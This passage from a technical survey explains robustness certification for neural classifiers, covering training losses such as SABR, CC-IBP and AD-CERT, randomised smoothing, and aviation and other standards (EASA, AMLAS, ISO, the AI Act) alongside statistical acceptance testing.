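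The attack runs once for each rival class to maximise that rival's lead over the correct class, and the loss combines the separate maxima. A single attack on the cross-entropy could miss an error. Suppose there are two rival classes. At one point, both trail the correct class by 0.1. At another, one leads it by 0.2 and the other trails it by 3. Cross-entropy is 1.03 at the first point and 0.82 at the second, so a single attack would return the first point, where the classification is correct, and miss the error at the second.

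Joint training of the two parts needs one more device. The weights of the first part affect the loss only through the limits of the box at the cut, and the attack's endpoint has no well-defined derivative with respect to those limits. Mao and colleagues supply a substitute, which they call the gradient connector. For a neuron with lower limit l, upper limit u and attack value a, they set the derivative of a with respect to l to

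max(0, 1 − (a − l) / (c(u − l))), with c = 0.5,

and use the mirror image for u. If the attack ends on the lower limit, the whole gradient passes to that limit. If it ends a quarter of the way up, half passes, and from the middle upwards none does. A simpler rule would pass the gradient only when the attack ends exactly on a limit. Attacks often end elsewhere, and the rule would then jump between 0 and 1 after a tiny change in the box.

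Finally, the program multiplies this loss by the ordinary interval loss. The gradient of the product weights each loss's gradient by the value of the other loss, so the update mostly follows the TAPS term on examples where the interval loss is much higher than the TAPS loss.

TAPS does not improve on intervals in the two-neuron example. Cutting the network after the ReLUs gives the box [0, 2] × [0, 1.8]. The rest of the network is linear, so the attack reaches the corner (0, 1.8) and returns the interval margin of −1.3. TAPS can help only where intervals would add further error after the cut. On a small convolutional network, Mao and colleagues found that SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was a sixth of the error from intervals, and that TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they reached 22% certified accuracy at an epsilon of 1/255.

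### Mixing an attack with a bound

The attack and the interval bound can also be combined without any new region or cut. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, take weighted averages of the two. Write z_adv for the margin at the attack point and z_IBP for the lower limit from intervals. For two classes, with L(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), their two main losses are

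MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · L(z_adv) + α · L(z_IBP)

CC-IBP: L((1 − α) · z_adv + α · z_IBP)

MTL-IBP averages the losses, while CC-IBP averages the margins and then computes one loss. With more than two classes, the correct class has a margin over each of the others, and CC-IBP averages each margin separately.

In the example, suppose the attack finds x = −1. Then z_adv is 0.5, with a loss of 0.474, and z_IBP is −1.3, with a loss of 1.541. At α = 0.5, MTL-IBP averages the losses and gives (0.474 + 1.541)/2 = 1.008. CC-IBP first averages the margins to −0.4 and gives a loss of 0.913. The CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss at the same α because cross-entropy is convex, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values. A third variant, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the losses and exponentiates the result, which gives 0.855.

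All three values are above the true worst-case loss here, but nothing guarantees this. If the attack gets stuck at x = 0, where the margin is 0.7, CC-IBP's margin is 0.7 − 2α. At α = 0.05 this is 0.6, the same margin SABR gave with λ = 0.05, and the loss again understates the worst case.

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses *expressive* if a single parameter α moves it continuously, and without ever decreasing, from the attack loss at α = 0 to the sound bound at α = 1. SABR's losses are expressive, with λ as α. De Palma and colleagues hypothesize that this range matters more than the particular formula because it lets the developer match the training to the verifier. If α is too small, the network will be hard to verify even with a complete verifier. Raising α close to 1 lets plain intervals certify much of what the network classifies correctly, but lowers its accuracy. The less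 precise the verifier, the larger α should be. De Palma and colleagues keep α constant during training, whereas CROWN-IBP shifted gradually between two sound bounds. For the attack, they mostly use a single gradient step from a random start, which takes little compute.

As evidence, they report that all three simple combinations perform as well as the best methods and greatly improve on earlier published results on TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet.

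### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

The most recent methods use *distillation*, in which a new network, the student, learns to imitate targets supplied by a fixed network, the teacher. Two papers from 2026 use adversarially trained networks as teachers. These networks classify better than certifiable ones and usually resist attacks better, although verifiers can prove little about them. This fits the view well, since an unproven network may supply part of the training signal as long as the student has to pass the verifier.

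De Palma published CC-Dist in February 2026. Teacher and student have the same architecture, and the student learns to imitate the teacher's *features*, the activations that enter the last layer. For each feature, the program computes the student's value at the attack point and its interval limits over the whole box, and averages the value with each limit using the same α as CC-IBP. This gives a lower and an upper end. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value, on the unmodified input, to whichever end is further away. The full loss is

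CC-IBP loss + β · (sum of the penalties over all features),

where β is 5 divided by the number of features.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, published AD-CERT in June. It works on the predicted probabilities and leaves the interval bound alone:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher at x ‖ student at x_adv) + α · interval loss.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero when they agree. Up to a constant, this term is adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. This gives the student a finite target, whereas the ordinary adversarial training loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows without limit. For example, if the teacher gives 80% to one class and 10% to another, the divergence is smallest when the student's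 scores for them differ by log 8, about 2.1. However, the term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss. This is acceptable under the view described here, because a sound verifier checks the result.

The table gives the improvements that three of the papers report over a chosen baseline. Each cell lists the baseline's figure first and the new method's second.

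| Method and baseline | Dataset and epsilon | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR against interval training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84% → 79.24% | 52.85% → 62.84% |
| SABR against interval training | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92% → 28.85% | 17.87% → 20.46% |
| CC-Dist against CC-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% → 81.59% | 63.51% → 64.43% |
| CC-Dist against CC-IBP | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% → 43.86% | 26.45% → 27.61% |
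| AD-CERT against CC-Dist | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.55% → 79.21% | 64.60% → 65.08% |
| AD-CERT against CC-Dist | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.78% → 40.06% | 27.88% → 28.19% |

The baselines for SABR and AD-CERT come from earlier papers, so these rows are weaker evidence than a comparison under common tuning. SABR's first row is still hard to dismiss because SABR gained about ten points or more on both measures. CC-Dist's gains are smaller but solid, since De Palma trained each network six times and the 95% confidence intervals in its rows do not overlap.

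AD-CERT looks more like a trade-off, with up to half a point more certified accuracy than the published CC-Dist networks but two to four points less standard accuracy. Its lead is small relative to De Palma's intervals for CC-Dist, which extend about 0.2 points either side of the mean. However, the lead grew to as much as 5.40 points when Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings.

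Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has barely improved at the larger epsilon of 8/255. Interval training reached 34.97% in the comparison by Müller and colleagues, SABR raised this to 35.13%, and AD-CERT reached 35.84% four years later. Standard accuracy rose by almost five points across these three methods. SortNet, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, certifies 40.39%, and De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations on this benchmark.

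### When the training estimate is wrong

The network in the example so far is robust, so an estimate that understated its worst-case loss did no harm. The division of labour matters more when the network is not robust and the estimate misses this. Consider a different network, with margin

z2(x) = 0.7 − 8 · ReLU(x − 0.9)

on the same box, [−1, 1]. The margin is 0.7 almost everywhere. Beyond x = 0.9 it falls steeply, crosses zero at x = 0.9875 and reaches −0.1 at x = 1. The network is not robust, and its worst-case loss is 0.744.

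A gradient attack from x = 0 finds no slope and returns a margin of 0.7, for a loss of 0.403. SABR with λ = 0.1 then places its small box at [−0.1, 0.1], where the neuron is off, and also returns 0.7. Each random restart has a one in twenty chance of landing where the margin slopes, so ten restarts all miss about 60% of the time. Neither the attack loss nor the SABR loss leads training to reduce the weight of 8 that causes the problem.

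A complete verifier splits on the neuron. For x ≤ 0.9 the margin is 0.7, so that part is safe. For x ≥ 0.9 the margin is the straight line 0.7 − 8(x − 0.9), whose minimum is −0.1 at x = 1. The verifier returns x = 1 as a counterexample and does not issue a certificate. An incomplete verifier based on intervals would not issue one either, because the neuron's output lies in [0, 0.1] and the lower bound on the margin is therefore −0.1.

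CC-IBP lies in between. At α = 0.5, with the attack still stuck at 0, it averages 0.7 and −0.1 to a margin of 0.3. The loss is 0.554, which is below log 2, so a reader who mistook it for a sound bound would conclude that the network is robust. But unlike the attack loss and SABR's loss, this loss falls when the weight of 8 falls, because that weight enters through the interval limit. Training on it can therefore correct the fault.

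### Heuristic training with a sampled certificate

Randomised smoothing splits the work in the same way but replaces the verifier with a theorem and a sampling procedure. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any base classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every number in x.

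Suppose that f gives the winning class with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then g returns the same class for every input within Euclidean distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 0.5.

The proof uses the worst possible f that returns the winning class with probability p under the noise around x. If an attacker moves x a distance d in some direction, this f divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. It returns the winning class up to a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in that direction and another class beyond. After the move, the winning class has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This is above one half exactly when d is smaller than R. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius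 follows from p alone.

The argument does not depend on f's layers or how f was trained, so f can be far too large for any verifier. Training matters because p has to be high. An ordinary network was not trained on images with this much noise and may classify them badly, so Cohen and colleagues add noise of the same σ to the training images. This is a heuristic, because the loss on noisy images does not bound the loss at the worst nearby image.

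Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. The program classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. It then classifies 100,000 new copies and computes a lower confidence limit on p from the number assigned to that class. If the limit is above one half, the program returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

Cohen and colleagues tested 500 full-resolution ImageNet test images, and 49% were classified correctly and certified to a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Each certificate has 99.9% confidence, so the expected number of false certificates among the 500 images is at most 0.5. The guarantee is also hard to compare with those for boxes. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the largest box that fits inside a ball of radius 0.5 allows each value to change by only about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

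The certificate applies to g, the idealised classifier with exact probabilities. A deployed system has to approximate g by a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input, which adds a small chance of error, and it sometimes abstains.

### Networks that the verifier cannot certify

A sound verifier prevents false certificates, but it cannot make a badly trained network certifiable. Training adversarially and leaving the rest to the verifier would give the best accuracy but few certificates, as the teachers in the distillation papers show. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's teacher classified 88.23% of unmodified images correctly and 73.26% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. His student did worse on both, at 81.55% and 70.71%, but on the first 500 test images the verifier certified 64.4% for the student and only 1.2% for the teacher. At 8/255 it certified none for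 the teacher.

The policy can fail even on handwritten digits. Melis and colleagues trained a teacher on MNIST that kept 98.97% accuracy under attack at an epsilon of 0.1. They gave their verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and it certified none of them. The teacher may be robust on nearly all of these images, but a user who asks for a certificate would not get one.

Much of the difference comes from undecided neurons, which are ReLUs that could be either on or off within the allowed region. Branch and bound may have to split on each one. Müller and colleagues used interval bounds to count them in networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On average, 1.18% of ReLUs were undecided after interval training, 3.67% after SABR and 65.5% after adversarial training.

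The training loss therefore still has to include enough of the bound to keep the network verifiable, and the right amount is found by trial and error. When Melis and colleagues lowered AD-CERT's α on TinyImageNet from 0.05 to 0.0005, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack kept rising, but certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

Even with a well-chosen α, the developer still depends on slow proofs. De Palma allowed the verifier up to 600 seconds per image, which is too long to certify new inputs in live operation.

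## The view that data, training and model should each be verified: aviation and other standards

Both views described so far end with a proof about a finished network. Aviation regulators would not approve a system on such a proof alone, even a correct one. They want separate evidence about the requirements, the data, the training, the trained network and the program that runs on the aircraft. They also want some of it to come from data and people independent of the development work.

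Suppose that a camera on an aircraft feeds a classifier that answers "traffic" or "clear", and that 1% of the test images show another aircraft. A network that gives "traffic" a probability of 1% on every image misses every aircraft, yet its average cross-entropy is only 0.056 and its standard accuracy is 99%. Because its output never changes, a verifier can prove it locally robust at any epsilon, so its certified accuracy is also 99%. The proof is correct, but the mistake was made earlier, when nobody set a minimum detection rate for traffic or checked whether the average loss was related to that rate.

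Conventional avionics software has a safeguard against this kind of fault. Engineers break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for each piece of code, and every piece traces back to a requirement. A trained network has no line of code for "detect an aircraft at three kilometres", only weights that came from the data and the loss. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) argues in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

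A proof about fixed weights does not depend on how they were trained, so the view that data, training and model should each be verified is too strong if taken literally. But outside the certified regions, users rely on the assumption that the test images resemble what the camera will see, and only evidence about the data can support that assumption.

### The shape of the process

Engineers draw ordinary aviation development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests at each level. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how a project that ended in 2020 turned the V into a W. The project was a collaboration between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. The first half of the W covers data, training and verifying the trained model. The second half covers converting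 that model for the aircraft's computer and verifying the converted version.

EASA set out the process in detail in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a human, and Level 2 systems work with one as a team. EASA calls the process learning assurance, and the paper divides it into numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval.

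The applicant does almost all of the work. EASA marks some objectives to be satisfied "with independence", depending on how critical the component is. In aviation practice this means that whoever checks an item must not have developed it, though both people may work for the same company. EASA also expects outside parties, including the approving authority, to be able to audit safety-related systems.

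### Requirements and data

The applicant first writes down what the classifier must achieve and under which conditions. These conditions form the *operational design domain*, a list of parameters with permitted ranges. For the traffic camera, the parameters might include altitude, visibility, the position of the sun and the amount of blur from vibration. Experts in the aircraft system and in model development check whether the parameters are complete and their ranges correct. The applicant should also set the traffic camera's minimum detection rate at this stage.

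A second set of requirements concerns the data, including its origin, accuracy, labelling rules and the independence of the datasets. The applicant collects and labels data to meet these requirements, then divides it into three sets. During training, the applicant uses the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to compare versions of the model. The test set is used only for verification.

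At this step the applicant has to check the data against the operational design domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide every parameter's range into intervals and count the data points in each combination. Ten parameters with ten intervals each give 10 billion combinations, and a million images can fill at most 0.01% of them. For the later performance evaluation, EASA asks only for coverage of all pairs of parameters, which here means 45 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 4,500 cases. A test set can cover those and still miss a fault that appears only when low sun, haze and vibration coincide.

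The applicant must also check that the data is representative, meaning that conditions occur in it in the right proportions. For a single number such as altitude or image brightness, a standard statistical test can compare the dataset with the expected distribution. EASA warns that this may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. An alternative from the first CoDANN project is a function that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the intended domain. The applicant tests this function, without needing labels, by checking that it returns a high value for data from the domain and a low value for data from elsewhere.

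The applicant has to look for errors, including labelling mistakes. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data point with the other two sets. This condition is weak on its own, because two video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture. The applicant's data requirements therefore have to specify more separation, for example by keeping all the data from a flight in the same set.

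### Training and the verification of the trained model

Before training starts, the applicant records the type of model, the learning algorithm, how the weights are initialised, the expected performance and the choice of loss function. The applicant must also explain how the loss function relates to the performance metrics. In the traffic example, the applicant would have to explain how average cross-entropy relates to the share of aircraft missed, and a competent reviewer would probably notice that a network can do well on one and fail completely on the other. EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in operation, so the weights are fixed after training.

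The applicant must also supply "quantifiable generalisation bounds", limits on how far performance in operation can fall below performance in development. EASA gives a classic example from statistical learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is below

√( (d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where n is the number of training examples. The number d, called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that this type of model can label in every possible way. For d = 1 million and a million training images, the formula gives about 0.83. The error rate in operation could then be up to 83 percentage points higher than in training, which tells the applicant nearly nothing. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 124 billion images.

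EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. It mentions that the applicant can use a large additional test set in the testing phase to obtain bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity. Statistical testing is therefore the practical way to meet this objective for now.

During training, the applicant keeps the loss and error-metric curves and shows that the training process is reproducible. The applicant then carries out *learning process verification*, measuring the trained model's performance on the test set and testing it against each requirement. The applicant also tests the model under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, across the whole operational design domain, and under adverse conditions, such as snow or fog. Other tests use inputs from outside the domain and deliberately misleading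 inputs.

Under another objective, the applicant analyses how much the learning algorithm's result changes when the training data or the random starting weights change. Measuring only accuracy can make training look more stable than it is. Le and Cao's networks, which differed only in their random seed, were almost equally accurate but varied widely in how many images a verifier could prove robust.

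An applicant who fails at this stage goes back to the data or the training settings. EASA notes that this may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new one. Cima and colleagues likewise allow several models to be evaluated on the same test set only under careful control.

### From the trained model to the aircraft

After the network passes these tests, engineers turn it into the program that will run on the aircraft, which EASA calls the *inference model*. They remove the parts that only training needs, convert the model into another format, perhaps change how it represents numbers, and compile it for the aircraft's hardware. The applicant sets requirements for the inference model in advance, such as the longest permitted running time and how far its outputs may differ from those of the trained model. Existing aviation standards for software and hardware apply to the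 coding. They do not yet cover graphics processors, on which many networks run, and EASA expects to need specific guidance for them.

The applicant then verifies the inference model by rerunning the same test set, repeating the stability and robustness checks, and examining differences between the computers used for training and for verification. Another objective is to show that the conversion has not damaged the properties established earlier. EASA expects applicants to need specific methods for this, such as formal proofs.

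A small example shows why running the test set again may be insufficient. Let the margin of the correct class be

z(x) = 1 − 10 · ReLU(x − 0.9)

for x in [−0.95, 0.95]. Its minimum is 0.5, at x = 0.95, so a verifier certifies the whole interval. Now suppose that the aircraft's computer stores numbers in steps of 0.25 and cuts off the remainder. (Real formats are much finer.) The 0.9 becomes 0.75, and the margin at x = 0.95 falls to −1. Every input above 0.85 is now misclassified, and the original certificate says nothing about this network. If the test set has no inputs between 0.85 and 0.95, the two versions score exactly the same on it.

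The last step at the level of the model is to recheck the earlier ones. Cima and colleagues call this *independent data and learning verification*, and EASA describes it as "verification of verification". The applicant confirms again that the operational design domain was right, that the datasets met their requirements and that the test set covered the whole domain. The applicant also checks the test procedures and the explanation for every discrepancy in the results, and then uses conventional methods to verify the requirements for the complete system, with the classifier in place.

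EASA will initially accept only applications in which the machine learning component contains nothing at the two highest aviation assurance levels, A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It set this limit because operational experience is limited and the field still lacks methods for some of the most challenging objectives. Models trained without labels face a stricter limit, partly because it is harder to bound their performance on new data.

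### What the trials found

Cima and colleagues report on the second EASA and Daedalean project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and studied a real system for detecting other aircraft by camera. The first project had concentrated on performance guarantees in the abstract, with little attention to the machines on which a network is trained and used. The second found that these machines are often complex platforms with their own risks, and treated it as a fundamental requirement that the guarantees still hold when a network moves from the training machine to the one where it is used.

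The second project also returned to monitoring inputs during flight. A performance figure from a test set applies only while the camera captures the kind of images that the test set represents. Cima and colleagues therefore regard checking that inputs fit the expected distribution as a prerequisite for any guarantee on unseen data. A certificate computed before take-off cannot supply this check, because the check depends on the images captured in flight.

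By the end, the two projects had investigated every step of the W, but they had not taken a product through every step to approval. Cima and colleagues list points for further research and standards work. The cooperation gave EASA access to a real system, but it was not an independent test of whether the process works, because Daedalean helped write the process by which a regulator might later judge its products.

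The broader trial was the MLEAP project, in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis spent two years on the objectives that looked hardest to meet. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes experiments on three applications:

- transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong despite noise and different accents,
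- finding lightning damage and dents in images of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%,
- replacing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, with a neural network.

The ACAS Xu application is unusual because its goal is defined exactly. The tables give the right answer for each of their entries, so there is no annotator to make mistakes, and the developers can compare the network with the tables entry by entry. The other two applications depend on people to label recordings and images, as is normal for a classifier.

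The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative, and drew on more than 80 references for ways to assess them. It tried the most relevant methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones and finally on the aviation tasks. None of the methods isolated even a subset of the factors. Most had been designed for other purposes, and experts had to interpret their results carefully. Tests on numerical representations of speech gave no useful results. The consortium dismissed few of the methods and found the results encouraging overall, but concluded that no single method or tool was enough for any problem.

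This weakens an important part of the view. The reason for checking data separately was that a proof about the network cannot show whether the tested inputs represent the real ones. If the data check consists of expert judgement supported by several vague measurements, it is much less rigorous than the proof it is meant to complete. It may still be worth having, since an expert can notice that the data is missing night flights, which a verifier cannot do.

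The consortium also reviewed common mistakes by developers, such as using inappropriate training objective functions, splitting data poorly and choosing unsuitable evaluation metrics. Another pitfall concerns generalisation bounds, because some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A network that scores better on such a measure may therefore do worse on new data.

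### Where the aviation rules stand in late 2026

None of the European aviation material described here is yet a binding rule. The concept paper is guidance that EASA can refer to in individual certification projects. Formal rulemaking began on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning.

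NPA 2025-07 is a general framework. A second notice, planned for 2026 according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), is to apply it to the specific rules of each part of aviation. EASA intends to amend all related certification specifications and their accompanying guidance. A list of recent work that EASA prepared for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 included the first notice but not the second. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of the work lasting until 2027.

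On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. According to *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment* (EASA, 2026), the proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic methods and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no human present.

A joint committee of EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States is writing the industry's own standard, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing standards with the committee's draft list of learning assurance objectives. Only three covered more than half of the list. Because the comparison used the committee's own objectives, it measures how much existing standards differ from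 the new one, not how good they are.

The standard is behind schedule. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. That same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, still lists the document as a draft and gives targets of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for supporting material. The first version will also be narrower than EASA's proposals. The Air Current reports that it will cover only models trained on labelled data and then frozen. Most classifiers discussed in this reference are of that kind.

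### The same separation outside aviation

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), separates developers from verifiers more strictly. It divides the data into development data, internal test data and verification data. Developers may use the internal test data to judge their own progress, but they may not see the verification data, and the people who run the verification must record the measures used to keep it from the developers. This matters even when the datasets share no data points, because a developer who has studied the verification images can tune the model to them without copying any into the training set.

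AMLAS also requires a different end product, a written argument that the component is safe enough for its particular use. Evidence from each stage supports the argument, and a reader can challenge it at any step. AMLAS includes both testing and formal verification among the ways to verify a model.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 24029-2 in 2023. Of their documents, it is the closest to the methods of the previous two sections. It describes how to state a robustness property of a neural network and prove it with formal methods, including abstract interpretation, the family that includes interval bounds. It covers the model but not the rest of the development process. A more recent draft, the technical specification ISO/IEC 42119-3, covers verification more widely. It groups formal methods with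 simulation and evaluation, and treats all three as complements to testing.

For safety functions in machinery and industrial plants, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469 of 2024, which sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class, and additional methods can fill the gaps in them for the second. No known methods are sufficient for the third. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a three-part specification with requirements, guidance and examples. Both build on IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, which requires the assessor to be more independent as the risk rises, and to come from a separate organisation at the highest level.

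ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers cars. It treats a dataset much like a component, with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance, and connects this work to the established safety standards for road vehicles.

The EU's AI Act is the only law among these documents. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no figures and prescribes no method of proof. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

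These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports new start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. The Act applies to aviation indirectly, through changes to aviation's own basic regulation, so EASA is drafting separate rules.

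| Document | What it covers | Independence of the check | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Requirements, data, training, trained and converted model | Separate test data, and separate people for some objectives | No |
| AMLAS | The same stages, joined in a safety argument | Developers have no access to the verification data | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness of the network | Not addressed | No |
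| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | Through IEC 61508, up to a separate organisation | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles and their datasets | Separate test data, with reviews under existing vehicle standards | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Often the provider's own assessment | Yes, from 2027 and 2028 |

The Act is the only one of these documents with legal force, but it is among the least demanding about who does the checking. For most of the uses it classes as high-risk, a provider can assess its own compliance without an outside body. A contract or a regulator can make a voluntary standard compulsory for a particular product, as often happens in aviation.

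### What the documents ask about the loss, and what they accept as proof

EASA deals with the training loss more directly than the other documents. The applicant must explain the loss and record its curve. Choices made while planning the training may also create requirements that do not trace back to any requirement for the aircraft. The applicant must validate these and pass them to the engineers who carry out the safety assessment, so someone outside the training team could, in principle, object that the loss does not account for missed aircraft.

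The AI Act's annex on technical documentation similarly requires providers to describe what the system is designed to optimise for. Under AMLAS, developers record and justify their design decisions. Neither AMLAS nor EASA sets a test that the loss must pass. A developer could use ordinary cross-entropy, interval training or an unproven estimate such as SABR, as long as the explanation is convincing and the trained model meets its requirements.

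EASA's guidance makes an exception for applicants who use a commercial model trained by another company: the objective that mentions the loss function does not apply. The applicant can rely on the supplier's documentation for several other training objectives, but still has to prepare a test set that meets the data requirements and verify the resulting system on it. Without this exception, few bought-in models could qualify, because suppliers rarely disclose how they trained them. But it means EASA is prepared to approve a classifier whose loss function the applicant has never seen, if the later checks succeed.

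That is close to the reasoning of researchers who train on unproven estimates and leave the proof to a verifier. EASA applies the same logic to AI-based tools that aviation companies use. In its 2026 conference paper, it suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without such a check, the tool itself needs qualification. EASA and these researchers differ mainly on whether a verifier's proof amounts to full verification of a classifier. EASA thinks it does not, because current formal methods appear limited to "local evaluations", meaning the neighbourhood of particular inputs.

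EASA nevertheless calls formal proof a promising way to show robustness in adverse conditions, and suggests that the same tools could find damaging inputs to add to the training data. It expects such methods to be necessary when the trained model is converted for use on the aircraft. EASA therefore sees the greatest need for proof in showing that the trained and converted versions of a network behave alike within a stated tolerance. A robustness certificate for the trained version does not establish this, but a verifier can check it by treating the two versions as one larger network and bounding the difference between their outputs.

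## The view that the finished classifier should be judged by statistical testing

Much of the aviation process is meant to help predict how a classifier will perform in operation. Some researchers and certifiers would rather measure that performance directly. A tester draws fresh inputs at random from the conditions in which the classifier will work, counts its mistakes and compares the count with a limit set in advance. If the classifier passes, it does not matter which loss or training data the developer used.

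Training optimises a proxy such as cross-entropy, and slight changes to the training settings can produce a very different model. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) therefore argue that nobody can predict a classifier's behaviour from its training. They would instead test classifiers the way randomised studies test drugs.

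This view leads Nessler and colleagues to reject rules that EASA and the AI Act treat as basic. They call direct restrictions on the design of the training set "at best futile", because examples do not influence the trained network equally, however representative they are. A developer may also have good reasons to add artificial images or extra copies of difficult ones. They would leave such choices to the developer and regulate the test.

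### From the field of use to a decision

The tester first has to define the field of use precisely enough to sample from it. No formula gives the probability of every image a camera might take, so Nessler and colleagues ask for a description of how someone could collect one random case at a time. For the traffic camera in the previous section, the tester could pick a random flight from the airline's schedule, pick a random second of that flight, and take the frame recorded by this model of camera. Independent engineers who know the field should all understand the description the same way. A list of permitted altitudes and weather conditions is not enough, because it leaves out how often each combination occurs.

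Testers should next choose the metric and the threshold based on an analysis of the risks. For the traffic camera, the metric should be the share of aircraft missed. The network that always answers "clear" had 99% standard accuracy, but it fails this test because it misses every aircraft.

The tester draws the sample only after training has ended. No information about the test cases may reach the training process, whether through correlated data or the engineers' knowledge. If 1% of frames show an aircraft, a sample with 3,000 aircraft requires about 300,000 random frames. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more often from critical situations, but only with a precise mathematical argument that corrects for the oversampling.

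The tester then runs the classifier, computes an upper confidence limit on its failure rate, and accepts the classifier if that limit is at or below the threshold.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that the classifier fails on a share p of all cases in its field of use. The chance that n independent cases produce no failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, a classifier whose failure rate is at or above the limit must have at most a 5% chance of passing. With p set to the limit, this requires

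(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Cases needed if none fails | Cases needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 299,600 | about 474,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion |

Unlike the generalisation bound in EASA's guidance, this formula does not depend on the size of the network.

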